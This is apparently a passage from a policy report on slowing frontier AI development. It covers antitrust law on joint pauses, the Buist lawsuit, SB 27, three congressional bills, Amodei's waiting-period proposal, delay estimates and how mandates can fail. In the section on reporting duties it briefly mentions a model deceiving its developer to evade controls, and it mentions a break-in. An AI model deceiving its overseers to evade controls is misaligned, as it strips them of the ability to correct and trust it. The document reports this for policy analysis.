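The Justice Department had brought a similar case half a century earlier. In January 1969 it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The carmakers had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on pollution-control devices without charge. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to get ahead of one another and had jointly decided when to install the devices. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved four devices from outside manufacturers, the carmakers found that they could fit controls to the 1966 models.

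The carmakers settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls and to license their patents for free. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the delay was illegal, so the case is a weak precedent. It does show that the government may challenge a joint delay in technology even if the companies never discuss prices.

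AI companies could answer that they would be holding back a danger, whereas the carmakers held back a protection. That distinction is morally sound but harder to apply in practice, because a model that can break into computers can also find the flaws that need fixing. The case also suggests that a pact should set minimum levels of safety work and never maximum ones. If developers agreed to spend no more than 20% of their computing power on monitoring, they would be repeating what the carmakers allegedly did.

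*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle because the Supreme Court did rule in that case. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to quote a price until a client had chosen an engineer. The society said that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It observed that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can be dangerous too, and said that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act and that only Congress could make one.

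AI executives who say that competition forces them to cut corners are making the engineers' argument. The Court held that judges may not ask whether competition is good for a particular industry, so better evidence of danger would not change the outcome. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. That is possible, but bad engineering also endangers people outside the sale, such as those who drive over a badly designed bridge.

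The ruling left some room for rules that help competition work. A shared safety test might qualify because it would help customers compare models. An agreement to delay models would be much harder to defend on that ground.

### Which joint acts are riskiest

The legal risk of a pause depends a lot on its design. Felstead applies the law to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, which pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger.

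Companies take little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, and the most if they formally agree to pause. An intermediate option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this is more defensible than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

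The same reasoning gives a rough ranking of other joint acts:

| Joint act | Legal risk | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Congress for a law | Very low | Using the meetings to make a private deal |
| Sharing safety findings | Low | Including prices, launch dates or training plans |
| Common testing standards | Low to moderate | Refusing to deal with companies that fail, or designing the test to exclude a rival |
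| A joint waiting period | High | Delaying sales as well as internal use |
| An agreed cap on training | Very high | Dividing the permitted training among the companies |

Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected rivals that lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. Exchanging safety findings is also fairly easy to defend, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum already do it. The legality of an agreed waiting period is less clear. Anthropic's 14-day wait is legal because Anthropic chose it alone. If five companies agreed to wait 60 days, a lawyer could argue for the rule of reason because customers could still buy every finished model. But the agreement would restrict one way the companies compete, and later models would arrive more slowly. A lawyer could not make the same argument for an agreed cap on training.

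The joint acts with the least legal risk also do the least to slow anyone down. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Article 101 makes a forbidden agreement void, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise not to compete that breaks the Sherman Act. If a pause agreement were illegal, the deposits described in Section 6 would be a much weaker deterrent, because a company that cheated could argue in court that nobody had the right to keep its money.

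### The argument over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate discussions among the companies "or at least enable" them. He said the government would not need to take part but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman replied that safety work could begin without a waiver.

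Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Altman is right that some work can start now, because a company can admit evaluators or improve its own security without its rivals' consent. The legal difficulty is with the common limits on the rate of progress that Amodei includes in his second step. Amodei describes only "some forms of coordination" as legally challenging.

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, which would be legal if each company acted separately. But a refusal would not prove that they were insincere or that their proposal was "an election-season psyop", as Berkowitz quotes him suggesting. A company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown may keep racing because it doubts that its rivals will stop. A deal with them could remove that doubt, but the company might then need the antitrust waiver.

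Two Republican senators rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies at a Senate hearing on 15 September, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, which Mark (2026) reposted from Politico. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that if the companies were about to destroy the world, they should simply stop. Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude.

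Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be compatible, since an exemption could serve as a stopgap until Congress passed a law. The breadth of the request is a better reason for suspicion. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations, but by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

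Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides what they consider real leadership. Their case is strongest for the talks themselves, because competitors in other industries already meet lawfully under ordinary precautions. Lawyers approve the agenda and attend, nobody mentions prices or launch dates, and a neutral party collects any sensitive figures. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the ventures register. The Act would suit a shared safety laboratory, but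 it excludes most agreements that restrict what members research elsewhere, so it would not cover a pause.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of competition experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if agencies began weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh every other social goal as well. A third wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to keep AI safe. The Chamber represents business and chose the contributors, so their views may not be representative of the profession. Still, nearly all of them distrusted an exemption written by Congress, though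 they disagreed about much else.

### A lawsuit over public statements

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs, suing on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide, want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

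The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. They also argue that Amodei showed he knew the risk by mentioning a waiver, and that Altman showed intent by declining to wait for one. As further evidence, they cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

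This looks like thin evidence of a slowdown pact, since the replies set no rate, date or length of delay. Subscribers would also have to show that they received worse models than they otherwise would have. Lehane's remark could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed in those weeks. The plaintiffs could demand the records if a judge let the case proceed. Even a weak case may lead lawyers to tell executives to say less in public. That would be a loss, because public statements are one of the few lawful ways for rivals to learn that they share a concern.

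### Routes to legal cover

A president or an agency cannot simply waive the Sherman Act. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from oil companies that said federal officials had known of their scheme and approved of it. Federal enforcers can promise not to sue, but the promise would not bind customers or the attorneys general of the states. The routes to legal cover therefore differ mainly in whom they stop from suing:

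| Route | Whom it would hold back | What it needs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Federal enforcers, in practice | New guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC | Inquiry opened; old guidelines withdrawn |
| Advance review letter | The agency that writes it, in practice | A detailed plan from the companies | Procedure open to any company |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Federal, state and private plaintiffs | A government sponsor and a finding of a threat to national defence | Power in force; apparently unused for AI slowdowns |
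| Statutory exemption | Whomever Congress chooses | A new law | Sought in the defence bill; none in force by mid-September |

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a joint inquiry into new ones, and several submissions asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. Felstead wants the guidelines to specify when the rule of reason should apply to a pause. That would help a company's lawyers, but a judge could disagree. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem.

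To get a review letter, companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which can reply that it does not currently intend to challenge the agreement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Applying for either would force the companies to write down what they want to do, which none of them has done in public. The process can take months, which is why one of the Chamber's contributors asked for "prompt (!)" replies. The agencies can work faster, and in 2020 they promised to answer within seven days about projects to fight the pandemic.

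The Defense Production Act gives much stronger protection. After finding a threat to national defence, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors. Companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The government used this power for medical supplies in 2020 and for nuclear fuel in 2025.

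Both of those agreements aimed to increase supply, so a slowdown would be an unusual use of the Act. But the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which AI agents that attack computer networks could plausibly threaten. The larger obstacle is political, because an administration that dismissed the exemption request as an attempt to keep out competitors would have to sponsor the agreement.

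Congress could pass an exemption limited to particular acts, with government supervision and an expiry date. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Congress had enacted none by the time of the *Buist* lawsuit. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested copying the exemption that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. A close copy would protect Amodei's safety conversations but not an agreement to cap training, because it would cover only the sharing of information.

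None of these routes would protect the companies in Europe, where an American exemption has no force and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Even with an exemption, rivals might still refuse to make a slowdown agreement or break it. Felstead says the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term, is a law ordering developers to stop at stated levels of capability. Each developer would then be obeying the government, so there would be no conspiracy to sue over.

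## How a legally required slowdown would work

If a law required every developer to slow down, the companies wouldn't need to reach an agreement. But legislators would have to decide in advance much of what a company's managers can settle as they go. They would need to specify whom the law covers, what triggers it, what it limits, who decides doubtful cases, what the penalty is and how the slowdown ends.

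California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, answers most of these questions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of the groups behind it, set out its terms in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

| Part of a mandate | What SB 27 proposes |
|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations |
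| What triggers it | The date 1 April 2027, and after that each new or altered frontier model |
| What it limits | The share of computing power that goes to frontier research, and the use of new models in that research |
| Who decides | The California Office of Emergency Services, which could add other limits from July 2027 |
| The penalty | Court orders, and daily fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
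| How it ends | Each model's wait runs out after a set period, but the cap on research stays |

The bill does not yet specify the cap, the length of the wait or the percentage of revenue, and whether it slows anyone down will depend largely on those three numbers. Officials could also change the limits over time, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A law can take effect on a set date, as SB 27 would, or when models reach a specified level of capability. A date is known in advance but may be too early or too late. A capability trigger follows the danger more closely, but somebody has to measure the capability.

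Ending a slowdown is also difficult. If a law stopped large training runs for a year but allowed other research, developers would keep finding new methods, and the first large run afterwards could produce an unusually big jump in capability. A law could instead keep the limit until developers meet a safety standard, but the slowdown might then last indefinitely if nobody knew how to show that a model met it.

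### What a law could limit

| Quantity | How measurable it is | How a developer could avoid the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Fairly easy, from the number of chips and the time they ran | Use better methods that need less computation |
| Share of computing power spent on research | Harder, because it depends on the company's records | Count or classify the work differently |
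| Measured capability | Hard, because tests can miss what a model can do | Prepare the model for the tests, or dispute the results |
| Use of AI in AI research | Logs show the use but not always the purpose | Relabel the work, use exempt models or send it to another company |
| Release | Easy, because customers can see it | Keep using the model internally |

Legislators favor limits on training computation because it is a number that a developer can estimate before a run begins. But a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a developer could then build it without exceeding a limit of 10²⁵.

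SB 27's waiting period doesn't apply to models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model below that line can probably already beat the older, larger models that companies could still offer during a wait of several months, so they want the exemption removed or revised.

A limit on release is the easiest to enforce, but it slows research only indirectly, by delaying the revenue that pays for it. Limits on measured capability address the danger most directly and reward developers that make their models safer, but they require the most judgement. A limit on using AI in AI research targets the feedback loop behind most of the urgency in 2026.

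### What present law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers must document the models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also restrict sales of a model or have the model withdrawn.

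None of this sets a pace for AI development. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act comes closest. Its signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each developer writes its own criteria for that judgement.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. A company whose framework contains a promise to pause could therefore break the law by not pausing. However, the promise is binding only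 until the company removes it from the framework, which it can do as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that prohibition.

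Even the reporting duties have gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the two states generally count an incident as critical only if it caused actual harm, such as death or injury. They also count cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a similar incident might qualify only if it involved that kind of deception.

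This emphasis on disclosure is partly a reaction to the California governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. California is still working out how to apply SB 53, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects those choices to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

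The federal government has no comparable statute, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models under the Trump administration. As of October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. A rule that companies cannot read in full is a poor basis for holding them to a common pace, because no company can tell whether its rivals face the same limit.

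### Three bills in Congress, and a ban

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress that would put government power over AI models into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
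|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |
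| Limit on pace | None directly | None directly | Regulator can require limits on capability growth |

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The original version scaled duties such as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports to the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that it would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The December revision dropped this approach, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

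Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside the companies and wanted to make them compulsory for everyone (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). As with any limit on release, research with the new model could continue unless the licence also covered internal use.

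The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that addresses speed directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. But the draft only authorizes CAISI to require limits, so developers would not know the permitted pace until officials chose one.

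The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in April 2027, they would take effect in October 2028, seven months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

The sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January, so all three will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but Parekh points out that a bill still needs the president's signature.

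Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators did not expect this or two rival proposals to advance. A ban is simpler than a limit on the pace of development in that officials would not have to choose a rate. But they would need a workable definition of the forbidden system before anyone had built one. A ban that applied only to the finished system would also let companies keep racing until they were about to complete it, which is presumably why Sanders wants a pause as well. In 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, which would restrict future computing power but still let companies train AI on existing machines. In California, SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium.

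### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a law that would go beyond disclosure and approval. Its five principles are:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test and audit frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
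4. A waiting period limits how quickly new models can help to build their successors.
5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could stop an internal training run or a release after a defined administrative process. Parekh calls this something close to a licence to train, and the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz quotes him.

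In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. The November principles differ considerably from the draft and answer much of that criticism, but they are an outline without statutory wording.

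In the fifth principle, Amodei chooses capability thresholds over limits on the computing power used for research, a choice he had left open in September. He prefers thresholds because they reward safety work, while Lifland favours limits on research computing. Lifland's position is more practical for now because it is still hard to verify that a model is safe, but thresholds would become more attractive if the science of testing improved.

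### Sixty to ninety days

The most specific part of the plan is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period starts when training ends, but Amodei's outline leaves the legal details to whoever drafts the bill.

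The effect of a required wait depends partly on when the clock starts. SB 27 would count from the last change to a model's weights, so any further training would restart the clock. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it on the day a developer files a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. The fingerprint does not reveal the model, but it would let an inspector check later that the developer had used the version it filed. A developer could file versions while training continued, though each would have its own wait.

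"Significantly greater" also needs a point of comparison. Suppose the rule covers improvements of at least 20%, and a developer produces a series of models that are each 5% better than the last. If the law compared each model with the previous one, it would never cover any of them. Instead, annawang would compare each model with the last one that completed a wait. The fourth model would then be about 22% better than that baseline and would have to wait.

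Under SB 27, a developer could still train the waiting model further, test it, sell it to customers and use it for safety and security work. Researchers could also keep using older models. These permissions reduce what developers lose by waiting and give safety staff time with the new model, but developers could most easily cheat by abusing them. For example, a tool that finds faults in training code both improves security and speeds up capability research. annawang would also let the auditor release a named model early to deal with a specific emergency, such as an attack by a harmful model that only the new one could counter.

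How much would the wait slow a developer that finishes a new frontier model every four months? Suppose each model lets its researchers work r times as fast as the model before. During a wait of W days they use the old model and work at 1/r of the speed they could have reached. Each generation then takes longer by

W × (1 − 1/r) days.

| Speed-up from each new model | Delay per generation, 60-day wait | Delay per generation, 90-day wait |
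|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |

With a speed-up of 1.5 times, the 60-day wait would add about 60 days to three generations of models that would otherwise take a year. The estimate assumes that the developer obeys the rule, the rule covers every new model, and the speed of research determines when the next model is ready. If the developer is mostly waiting for computing power, the delay will be shorter.

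The same wait has more effect when progress is faster. If a developer produced a new model every 30 days, a 60-day wait would keep its researchers one or two generations behind, and each generation would take about 49 days. That is more than 60% longer, compared with 17% for the developer on a four-month cycle. Amodei's comparison of the wait to a nuclear reactor's "control rod" is therefore fair.

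More detailed models give delays of a similar size. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence and gave their result in the title, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both results come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent. Both are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In the four-month example with a speed-up of 1.5 times, an agency would have to extend the wait to 180 days to delay six generations by about a year in total.

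### How a mandate can fail

Disputes over thresholds could delay enforcement just when it matters. METR found it only plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. A developer in that position could keep training if the law required an agency to prove the crossing, but would have to stop if the law required the developer to prove that its model was still below the threshold. The burden of proof may therefore matter more than the threshold. Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland expects contested judgements whatever the rules say, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

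Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid fixed rules. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, who argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He would rely on competing private verifiers that are held accountable for real-world results. They could update their tests more quickly than a legislature. But verifiers hired by developers would have the same reason to be lenient as today's evaluators, so the government would need to check their work and be willing to withdraw their licences.

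Companies could try to evade any limit on how they use their models or computers by relabelling research as other work. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a developer could pick the method and assign its chips in whatever way makes its research share look smallest. Developers with many kinds of chip would have the most room to do this. Lifland and colleagues also worry about outsourcing. A start-up could buy access to a new model and use it for AI research during the wait, and the results might reach the developer. A law could ban such arrangements, but officials would have to distinguish them from ordinary sales to companies that do AI research.

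An agency can also have enough legal power but too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement restrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Suppose five developers each submit a model every four months, and one team needs six weeks to assess a model. The agency would need about two teams working all year. If each developer instead submitted a new version every two weeks, it would need 15. With too few teams, a backlog would form. If models could go ahead unless the agency objected in time, some would do so without being fully assessed. If they needed explicit approval, the backlog would itself slow developers down, and the length of the delay would depend on the agency's budget.

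The Institute for Security and Technology says that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The government agency would still have to compete for testers with companies that can pay far more.

Penalties may fail to deter violations if they come too late or are too small. SB 27's cap on research would start in April 2027, but independent checks of developers' reported figures would not begin until October 2028. If a developer gives each month 0.9 times the weight of the month before, partly because the race might end first, a $1 billion fine 18 months away would deter it about as much as an immediate fine of $150 million. At $1 million a day, a year of violations would cost $365 million, little more than a third of what the smallest developer covered by the bill spends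 on frontier research. A fine set as a percentage of worldwide revenue could be much larger, but the bill leaves the percentage blank.

Lawsuits have the same problem with timing, because victims can usually sue only after the harm. An order to stop works sooner, and SB 27 would let California's attorney general ask a court for one. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would not have to wait for the rest of the law. Either would give a group of rivals a means of enforcement it lacks, but only if officials learn of a violation while the training run is still going.

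## Arguments for company discretion and for legal compulsion

A court order can stop a training run, but doing so is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time well. When people first debated a pause in 2023, they disagreed about whether the time would be useful. Those who now agree that it would be still disagree about whether companies or governments should control the pace.

### What the extra time would be for

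In 2023 Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit group EleutherAI, argued that a pause would harm alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers improve a system by repeatedly watching it misbehave and correcting it. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to test and relied on theories that she thinks were mostly unproductive.

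Amodei agrees about 2023. He compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

Belrose's argument implies that researchers will stop making safety discoveries soon after capabilities stop advancing, while Amodei's implies that they would still be learning from models like today's after an extra year or two. That time would be worth little unless the lessons also applied to stronger models. If methods that work on one generation of models regularly fail on the next, Belrose's objection still applies in 2026.

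The evidence so far supports Amodei's position for short delays. During its eleven-day pause in September, OpenAI found several previously unknown flaws in its test environments, though these told it little about its models' aims. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* cites an Anthropic project in which AI models proposed and tested ideas about an open safety problem. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% over a similar period of five to seven days. Researchers would therefore have capable assistants during a pause now that nobody had in 2023, if they can trust the assistants' work.

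AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra time is worth most late in AI development, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. Its writers all favour slowing sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about slowing sharply today, which some call clearly good and others call neutral or weakly good.

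A slowdown would also free a lot of computing power. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The companies would have to publish most of the code and results from their safety research. Officials would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but a company that passed off capability research as safety research would be giving its discoveries to its rivals. Fist and Khan suggest moving staff and chips into bringing existing AI to other fields and into defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

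*We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of the July employees' statement, argues for slowing down to give a fragile society time to adapt. This benefit doesn't depend on safety research, but it probably requires a longer slowdown than the research does. Congress can take several years to act, and most of the delays estimated in Section 9 are a few months.

### Would progress come back all at once?

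Belrose also expected trouble when a pause ended, because chips would have kept improving and developers could suddenly train a model far stronger than anything researchers had tested. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this potential "overhang", meaning how much leading companies could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power at the end of a ten-year pause. Better training methods could add to this gain. The table assumes that they halve the computation needed for a given capability every eight months, as in the example in Section 9. It also assumes that a pause on large training runs doesn't slow any other research.

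| Length of pause | Gain from cheaper chips | Gain from better methods | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.03 times | 1.13 times | 1.2 times |
| One year | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | 3.7 times |
| Three years | 2.3 times | 23 times | 52 times |

These figures are probably too high, because a long pause would discourage investment. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) argues that a pause would reduce infrastructure spending and the number of people entering the field, so developers would still face bottlenecks when it ended. A commenter on the essay replied that governments would most likely cap only the largest training runs and let other research continue. The commenter also imagined three new generations of chips in three years, each four times better than the last, which would give a 64-fold gain from chips alone. That is far above Belrose's rate, and new generations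 have usually taken about two years.

Much depends on whether a developer resumes its old rate of progress after a pause or catches up to where it would have been, a question raised by AI Impacts. If it resumes the old rate, every later model arrives later by the length of the pause. If it catches up, the delay disappears, and safety researchers have to deal with several generations of progress at once. No frontier developer has paused for long enough to show which happens, and Anthropic's six-week pause will provide little evidence because any jump from catching up would be too small to notice.

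The objection is strong against a multi-year cap on large runs that ends on a fixed date, but weak against a waiting period, which allows continuous progress. AI Futures Project worries most about long international agreements, under which idle chips could pile up as "dry tinder" and fuel very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

### What companies know and how quickly they can change course

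Engineers at a frontier developer can watch a training run hour by hour, while an official may read about it weeks later. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the general point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. Their rules can then be burdensome and ineffective.

But a company that knows about a danger may still have reasons to ignore it. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings before the summer's break-ins. A law can also give outsiders better access to the information by placing evaluators inside the companies, or it can set limits that require little expertise. An official needs much less knowledge to require a company to wait 60 days before using a model in research than to specify how the company should make the model safe.

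Companies can also revise a promise in weeks. Amodei writes that when Anthropic set itself a rigid list of safety requirements, a very likely outcome was that unimportant items took up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A company can fix such a list far more easily than a legislature can fix a statute. The 95% is an impression, not a measurement, but no company has worked with such a list for longer. The same freedom allowed Anthropic in February to narrow its promise to pause. A statute can let an agency adjust the numbers, as SB 27 does, so that the rule can change without leaving the change to the regulated company.

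A badly chosen rule may also stay in force for years. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill from Anthropic that treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kevin Frazier had warned more generally in Lawfare in January that the definitions in AI bills may not fit future models.

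As chips get cheaper, start-ups will cross a compute threshold with models that are far from the frontier. SB 27's additional spending test protects them, but it doesn't cover the dangerous models that better training methods will let developers build with less compute than the threshold.

Some critics expect politicians to pass a bad law even if a good one is possible. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* summarises, and rejects, the policy writer Anton Leicht's view that any pause would likely be a "second best" one, in which one country pauses alone without supporting measures such as export controls, and that this would be worse than no pause. Fist and Khan share some of this worry. They think a frightened public could push politicians into draconian rules, citing the proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. They propose preparing better rules now, which seems right, because leaving everything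 to the companies until a crisis would make a hasty law more likely.

### The charge of regulatory capture

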